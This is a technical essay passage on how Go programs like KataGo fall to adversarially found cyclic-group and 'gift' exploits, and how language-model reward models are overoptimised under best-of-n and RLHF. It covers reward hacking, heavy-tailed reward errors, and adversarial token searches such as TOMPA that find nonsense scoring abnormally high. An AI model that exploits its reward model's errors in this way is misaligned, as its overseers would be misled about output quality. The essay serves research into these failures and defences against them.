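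Without further training, the adversary also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero, a Go program unrelated to KataGo, and 5 of 142 against Facebook's ELF OpenGo. Its search still modelled both programs as KataGo, so these results probably understate how vulnerable they are. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, provided better evidence. He learned the attack from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the top KataGo bot on the same server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. According to Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, other players have since beaten the Go programs Sai and Fine Art in the same way.

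### Why search did not repair the error

The cyclic group stays on the board whatever either side plays next, so the evaluator makes the same mistake in almost every position the search reaches.

Wang and colleagues checked that the ring itself causes the error. In a position from a real game, they swapped the color of one stone, which broke the ring. The swap changed the score by at most one point and didn't affect the winner, the best moves or which groups could survive. But it sharply changed the evaluation in many versions of KataGo, much as the pointless stones did in Lan and colleagues' tests.

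A search that reaches the capture gets the right score, but reaching it can take a very large number of visits. While every continuation scores about 0.99, the policy alone determines how the search divides its visits, so a move with a policy probability of 10% gets about 10% of them. If every move on the way to the capture has that probability, a line of six plies gets about one visit in a million and a line of eight about one in 100 million. Real probabilities vary, but each extra ply multiplies the number of visits needed. The search also needs more than one visit to the capture to noticeably lower an average of thousands of scores near 0.99.

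The adversary exploited this. In wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits, an older version, trained against at most 256 visits, left an average of 6.4 moves between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself. In the final version's wins against 10 million visits, the average was 8.4. If the search gives the relevant move 10% of its visits at each ply, it would need 100 times as many visits to cover those two extra moves.

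Wang and colleagues also took ten positions from games the older adversary had won, each at KataGo's last chance to win. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits. When they searched the positions again, it ranked a winning move first in 2 of them at 5,000 visits, 5 at 50,000, 7 at 250,000 and 8 at 500,000. They then took five such positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, and searched them with a billion. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

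Search does help, then, but an adversary that trains against more of it can find positions that need more still.

### How rare the positions were in training

Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. He says a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years and makes the Go news.

Wu also has a theory of what the network learned instead. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighboring points. The easiest way to count a group's liberties is to pass running totals along the chain of stones and add to them at each step. This gives the right answer for a group that branches like a tree. In a ring, the totals can keep circulating and count the same liberties several times, so a group that is about to die appears to have plenty. A correct method would take up more of the network's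 capacity, and with so few rings in the training games there was little pressure to learn it. He was over 70% confident in the general idea.

In December 2022 he spent several hours choosing positions with rings from the adversary's games, and KataGo's training began using them as starting positions for 0.08% of its self-play games. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. After two months he reported that the network's scores and move suggestions had shifted dramatically in many of these positions and were still improving. By May 2023 the original adversary won 5.9% of games against a new KataGo network without search, and none of 400 against it with search.

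Wu infers that rings must have been much rarer than a few tenths of a percent before, since the network hadn't learned them. That is likely, but his positions were also more instructive than natural ones. He chose pairs that differed only in the number of liberties or a similar detail, which isolated what the network had failed to learn.

Even if false wins of this kind occur in one game in 1,000, Wu's upper limit, and each lasts 8 moves in a game of 250, they make up only about one position in 31,000. They add about 0.00003 to the mean squared error, roughly a thousandth of the 0.033 that Cazenave measured for his Go network.

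### Who does the selecting

KataGo's search favors moves that lead to high-scoring positions, and a position where KataGo has a large ring gets close to the highest possible score. The search almost never reaches such a position in ordinary games, because the opponent has to help build a dangerous ring. The opponent must offer a small group for KataGo to enclose, then spend dozens of moves surrounding the ring while losing ground elsewhere. An opponent with a similar evaluator scores those moves as leading to certain defeat and plays something else.

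Over about a million training games, the adversary kept whatever beat KataGo, which pushed it towards positions where KataGo's score and the result differ most. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is adversarial Goodhart. KataGo's own search contributes to the loss by playing the moves that complete the ring and ignoring moves that would save the ring.

The error does KataGo practically no harm when its own search is the only thing selecting positions and the opponent won't help build the false win. KataGo gets stronger with more visits against ordinary opponents, and years of heavy use turned up no sign of the problem.

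That is right about KataGo's results in ordinary games but misleading about its evaluator. The error did not show up because opponents didn't choose moves that led to it, until someone had a reason to look for them. Now that the method is public, a strong amateur can use it by hand.

The error also looks like part of a heavy tail. If a network's errors were normally distributed with the same standard deviation as those of Cazenave's network, about 0.18, an overestimate of 0.99 would occur about once in 30 million positions. Even if rings were a hundred times rarer than Wu's limit, they would still be about ten times more common than that. This comparison is rough because it involves different networks, and one family of positions can't show the shape of the whole tail. The adversary's win rates don't help either, because they measure how reliably an opponent can reach the error, which has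 little to do with how often it arises without an adversary.

### Defences

After Wu's positions made KataGo almost immune to the original adversary, Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the improved networks. It then won 47% of its games against the May 2023 network with the network searching 4,096 visits per move, and 17.5% at 100,000 visits. It still used rings, but in a slightly different place on the board.

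Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The simplest was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. For the second, they repeated attack and defence for nine rounds, and in each round KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary. For the third, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which every part of the board can exchange information directly with every other part. If Wu's explanation depended on convolutions, a transformer might not have the problem. They trained it from scratch and estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits.

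The table gives the win rates of adversaries trained or retrained against each network. A dash means the paper's main summary does not include that win rate.

| Network | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | ring, last adversary of the series | – | 59% | 42% |
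| After nine rounds | ring, separately trained adversary | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | ring | – | – | 78% |

The gift attack works without a ring. The adversary gets KataGo to give up two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops KataGo from taking one back, so a dead group comes back to life. This attack weakens faster than the ring attack as KataGo searches more, so the error behind it seems to persist less.

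Every defence worked well against the attacks used to train it. In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training. By May the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, and the ring attack's from 65% to 3% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues then used 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the computing used to train the May network, to retrain an older adversary, which won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. Its rings are larger and more oblong than the earlier ones. They are no harder for a person to deal with, because capturing the stones inside still works, but what the network learned from one kind of ring carried over poorly to the next.

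The nine rounds also made the network weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the network that Tseng and colleagues started from beat the defended one in 66% of games, a gap of about 115 Elo points. The attacks were the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much computing as the defences.

The transformer result counts against the part of Wu's theory that blames convolutions. The original adversary, which had not been trained against transformers, won 2.5% of its games against this one at 512 visits. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea what the result would be. The result is still consistent with his point about scarce training data, since the transformer also learned from self-play, where cyclic groups are rare. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likelier cause, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

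Adding search did not close the gap in these experiments either. Against the strongest adversaries, each defended network needed a larger increase in search to start winning than it would need against a copy of itself.

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They didn't test the larger, stronger networks that KataGo began releasing that month, because their modified program couldn't run them without further work. Their results therefore don't show how KataGo's networks of 2025 and 2026 would fare. These were presumably trained on many more rings, which should make known attacks fail and new ones harder to find. But more than a year of such training hadn't stopped a new attack on the May 2024 network, so it would be surprising if the later ones were immune.

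## Language reward models under the same tests

KataGo's search could have corrected its score for a ring-shaped group only by reaching the capture. Text usually has no comparable event that would expose a reward model's mistake.

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a finished response and scores the quality of the response with one number. Developers usually show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the network to give that one the higher score. In best-of-*n*, a language model writes *n* responses and the one the reward model scores highest is chosen, much as a game program plays the highest-scored move. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers instead adjust the language model's weights so that it writes high-scoring responses more often.

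Text has no result under perfect play, so the experiments below take the true value to be either 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or the score of a larger "gold" reward model that stands in for human judgement.

### More candidates, fewer right answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports the most direct recent test. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion weights, wrote *n* answers to each question, with *n* up to 512, and a reward model chose one. The questions came from GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (other reasoning tasks). The table gives the percentage of chosen answers that were right, at the best *n* and at *n* = 512. The penalty lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers.

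| Test | Reward model, best *n* | Reward model, 512 | With penalty, best *n* | With penalty, 512 | Penalty alone, best *n* | Penalty alone, 512 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On all three tests, the reward model's choices got better and then worse as *n* grew. With 512 candidates, more than 99% of its picks come from the top 1% of scores. The answers it rated highest on BIG-Bench Hard were therefore almost always false wins (wrong answers with high scores), although a smaller *n* gave ten times as many right answers.

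In one such error, the reward model ranked a wrong answer to a GSM8K question first among 1,000 answers. In the question, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah, so Raymond and David differ by 100 pounds. The answer had four numbered steps but used half of David's amount instead of half of Sarah's, giving 50. On another question, the reward model ranked a short, correct answer 976th.

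The performance of two newer reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family also rose and then fell on GSM8K. All the reward models in this comparison were small, so the results don't show how far a much larger one could go before its choices got worse.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tested best-of-*n* with far more candidates, 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. They used a published reward model's scores as the true values and trained proxies with 44 million weights on its preferences, in some cases with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. In some runs the true value rose and then fell as *n* grew. In others the proxy disagreed with the true value from the start, and it was best not to select at all. They avoid the fall by tuning *n*, or by choosing a response at random with higher probabilities for higher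 scores. Both methods require the developer to already have the true values for a sample of responses.

They also state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the average true reward under best-of-*n* changes direction at most once, but this does not hold in general. Suppose the lowest-scored 90% of responses have a true reward of 0, the next 9% have 1, the next 0.9% have 0, and the top 0.1% have 1. The average true reward climbs to 0.73 at about 26 candidates, drops to 0.30 at about 250, and then rises towards 1. For best-of-*n*, the theorem holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the score rises. Without that condition, the average can fall and then rise again, for instance when genuine wins score slightly higher than false ones.

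### The overoptimisation curves

Measurements of this kind go back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of comparisons the study needed, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion weights as the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion weights on 90% of those labels. They then optimised against each proxy, by best-of-*n* or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold model's score.

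To compare amounts of optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution *P* has moved from another, *Q*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Here *Q*(*x*) is the probability that the starting model writes response *x*, and *P*(*x*) is the probability that the optimised model writes it. The divergence is zero if optimisation has not changed these probabilities. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats.

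For best-of-*n*, the divergence follows from the ranks alone. A response whose score beats a share *u* of all responses becomes *n u*ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the picks gives

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With 1,000 candidates, this is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats. Gao and colleagues plotted scores against the square root *d* of the divergence, here 2.43, and fitted the gold score by

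$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

with separate values of α and β for the two methods. A score of zero is the starting model's average.

The paper gives the fitted coefficients only as plots, so take α = 1 and β = 0.25 as an illustration for best-of-*n*:

| Candidates *n* | KL (nats) | *d* | Gold score if β were 0 | Gold score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
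| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β = 2, or about 147 candidates, where it reaches α²/4β = 1. (A caption in the appendix gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* curve from data up to *n* = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to 60,000, which the curve predicted well.

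Reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so KL can't be used to compare the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score, found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

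### Regressional or extremal

Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. With independent normal noise alone, the gold score would keep rising in fixed proportion to the proxy score. Proxy scores grew roughly in proportion to *d*, so the gap between their slope and α measures the regressional part. They consider the bend that β describes mostly extremal, because optimisation moves the responses away from those the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and for reinforcement learning a single α fitted proxies of every size.

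The argument rules out independent noise that is normal or confined to a narrow range. The errors could still be heavy-tailed, or their size could depend on the true value, and either can make selection backfire. Independent errors, however heavy-tailed, can at worst bring the chosen responses back to the starting average. The fitted curve falls below that average once *d* exceeds α/β. If real scores do the same, the errors must depend on the true value.

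The gold model makes mistakes too. When the prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the proxy's top choice among 10 responses was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 candidates the proxy preferred a description of a tornado, which the gold model scored at −0.34. Among 30,000 it chose a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. A falling gold score therefore shows that the small proxy model diverges from the large gold model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any gap between the gold labels and what people want.

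### Tails of the reward scores

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. Kwa and colleagues had examined this in 2024 with two reward models, one based on Pythia with 1.4 billion weights and Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) with both models. With Starling they also scored 16,000 texts of at most 133 tokens written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat.

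Besides histograms, they used probability plots, which compare the sorted scores with those expected from a normal or exponential distribution, and the Hill estimator, which uses the largest scores to estimate how slowly a tail falls. If the tail follows a power law, the Hill estimate should settle at a steady value as more of the large scores are included.

Pythia's scores for random tokens were close to normal. Starling's scores for the Llama texts were also close to normal, and the Hill estimate for them never settled. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens had a heavy tail. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and one outlier could indicate a heavy tail, but the Hill estimate was also consistent with a light one. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the Llama texts because a chat model is a more realistic starting point than random tokens.

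A sample of 30,000 provides little information about events rarer than one in 30,000, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for extreme scores directly. An algorithm changed tokens step by step to raise Starling's score and reached 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts. But the natural logarithm of the probability that Llama would write that sequence was −1,340. A policy (a rule for choosing responses) that used the sequence 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, and its average reward would rise by about 0.019. (Kwa and colleagues print 0.0257, which doesn't match their own figures.) With the same divergence, best-of-*n* could choose among 1.7 million responses.

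That search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a later one found more. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2026 attack called TOMPA, which searches for token patterns without regard to meaning and finds nonsensical text that reward models score abnormally high.

Kwa and colleagues point out that the reward and its error can have different tails, because the reward also contains the true value. A light-tailed reward still suggests a light-tailed error, since a heavy-tailed error would be hidden only if a heavy-tailed true value cancelled it. They think the error and the true value probably aren't independent in practice. In their explanation of Gao and colleagues' falling curves, the responses with the largest errors have features that lower their true value, so true value can fall even when the error is light-tailed.

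Best-of-*n* depends only on how the scores rank the responses, so the tail of the scores doesn't matter. Raising every positive score to the eighth power turns 2 into 256 and 3 into 6,561, which makes the tail far heavier, but the same response still has the highest score. Training with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the scores, because it weighs reward against divergence.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

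RLHF commonly maximises the average reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence from the starting model. The penalty is supposed to keep responses close to those the reward model judges accurately. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards under the starting model are heavy-tailed, policies can have arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small divergence.

Suppose the chance that a response scores above *t* is 1/*t*³. If a new policy gives a response scoring above 10,000 once in every 1,000 replies and otherwise behaves as before, the average reward rises by about 15, and the KL divergence from the old policy is 0.02 nats. If it instead gives a response scoring above a million once in every 100,000 replies, the average reward again rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. The divergence stays small because it depends on the logarithm of how much more likely a response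 becomes. Making a response a billion times as likely adds only about 21 nats multiplied by the small probability of using it. With an exponential tail, raising the average reward by 10 requires a divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

A policy like this gives almost the same responses as the starting model, so its true value hardly changes even though its reward is very high. Training won't necessarily produce such a policy. Reinforcement learning normally has to sample an extreme response before it can make it more likely, and a response with a starting probability of 1 in 10¹⁸ won't come up. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence will both grow.

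Zhang and colleagues tested how heavy tails affect training by making a reward model's scores heavier-tailed. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights on the scores of a proxy reward model with 0.5 billion weights, either unchanged or raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power with the sign kept. A larger reward model served as the gold standard. When they trained on the transformed scores with a KL penalty, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold score rose and then collapsed. The powers did not change the ranking of the responses, so the heavier tail of the training signal caused the difference.

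They then replaced KL with Rényi divergences, a family of measures that penalize large increases in a response's probability more heavily. For orders from 2 to 10, the gold score was much steadier. But they gave every divergence the same weight in the objective, and at these orders a Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same two models. Part of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty that kept the model closer to its starting point.

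### The chi-squared bound

The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of 1 + χ², where

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}-1\right).$$

Chi-squared averages the ratio of the probabilities, while KL averages its logarithm. In the example with a 1/*t*³ tail, chi-squared is about a million for the policy that aims above 10,000 and 100 million for the policy that aims above a million, so the policy with the smallest KL has the largest chi-squared.

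Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use it to limit the damage from an imperfect proxy without assuming independent or light-tailed errors. They require only that the proxy and the true value have a positive correlation *r* among the starting model's responses. Let Δ*U* and Δ*V* be the changes in the average proxy score and the average true value, each in standard deviations under the starting model. Then

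$$\Delta V\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta U-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

This follows from writing the standardised proxy as *r* times the true value plus √(1 − *r*²) times a remainder *W*, which is uncorrelated with the true value and has mean 0 and variance 1 under the starting model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average of *W* by more than √χ². Any gain in the proxy beyond that must come from the true value.

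A three-response example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that the loss can come close to the bound. The starting model gives the responses with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The correlation between true value and proxy score is 0.88, but a policy that maximises the proxy always gives the rare third response, the worst of the three. Chi-squared is then 49, and the bound allows a loss of 2.4 standard deviations of the true value. The actual loss is 2.2. None of the errors is extreme. The proxy overrates the worst response by 0.24 and underrates the best by 0.28.

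For best-of-*n*, chi-squared is (*n* − 1)²/(2*n* − 1), which grows roughly as *n*/2. If proxy scores are normal, the bound guarantees that selection does no harm only above a certain correlation:

| Candidates *n* | χ² | Proxy gain (standard deviations) | Correlation needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.54 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 49 | 2.51 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 499 | 3.24 | 0.989 |

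The guarantee covers the worst possible arrangement of errors, so selection can still help at much lower correlations. But a correlation measured on ordinary responses is by itself almost useless for predicting the result of selecting from 1,000 candidates.

In their RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues again used a larger reward model as the true value. The starting model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. If the proxy's errors had been independent of the true value, the score would have stayed near its starting level, so the responses the proxy overrated were also bad ones. Training with a KL penalty gave 16.81 (standard deviation 0.27 over five runs), and training with a chi-squared penalty gave 16.94 (standard deviation 0.07). Both penalties prevented the collapse, but the difference between them is too small to show which is better. Both results also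 use the best penalty strength the researchers tried, which a developer could not identify this way without access to the true value.

Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on the larger model directly because it could be hacked too with enough optimisation. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty worked like stopping early and didn't raise the gold score at a given divergence. The two results are compatible because stopping early also prevents a collapse.

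### What can test a finished text

A chess engine that overrates a position often corrects the error by searching a few plies deeper. Best-of-*n* scores each response once, and a finished text has no further moves or opponent's replies to search, so an isolated error does as much harm as a persistent one.

Errors in reward models also tend to follow features that many responses share, just as KataGo's errors follow rings. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. The study of direct preference methods found that correcting for length did not remove the overoptimisation and might have made it worse.

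A program can check some texts, for example by comparing an answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running code against tests. If a language model is right 10% of the time and the checker never errs, choosing any answer that passes succeeds 99% of the time with 44 candidates, and more candidates raise the rate further. If the checker also passes 1% of wrong answers, the success rate levels off at 92% as candidates are added. For a question that the model gets right once in 1,000 tries, it levels off at 9%. The checker's errors therefore matter most on hard questions, much as false wins matter most in positions with few genuine wins. Reinforcement learning against such a checker could lower the success rate, because it can make the wrong answers that pass more common.

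Yu and colleagues used the known solutions only to grade the picks, not to compute the penalty. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal values on the language model's answers to ordinary training questions. The network does this badly on answers unlike those, and the method subtracts its error from the reward. KataGo learns to predict its errors from what search found a few moves later, whereas Yu and colleagues' network is never trained on known reward errors, and their method treats unfamiliar answers as unreliable.

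That prevented most of the fall, though accuracy on GSM8K with the penalty still dropped 1.5 points from its peak. On BIG-Bench Hard, the penalty did better alone than with the reward model, whose scores near the top evidently made the results worse. Some of the gain may come from format. The prompt asked for the final answer in a fixed form, the penalty favored answers that used it, and a strict grader would mark down those that didn't.

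Retraining the evaluator on the responses that optimisation produces is closer to what game programs do. Gao and colleagues estimate its effect by splitting reinforcement learning over a distance *d* into *k* equal rounds with a fresh reward model in each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k.$$

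Four rounds add about 1.4β*d*. The part of the shortfall that α captures remains, because data from new kinds of response doesn't remove ordinary noise. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short, but they didn't test this.

KataGo's self-play does something similar continuously, and the rules of Go determine the result of every game. For most text, each round needs new judgements from people, who may prefer the same long, confident, wrong answers that the reward model scores highly.
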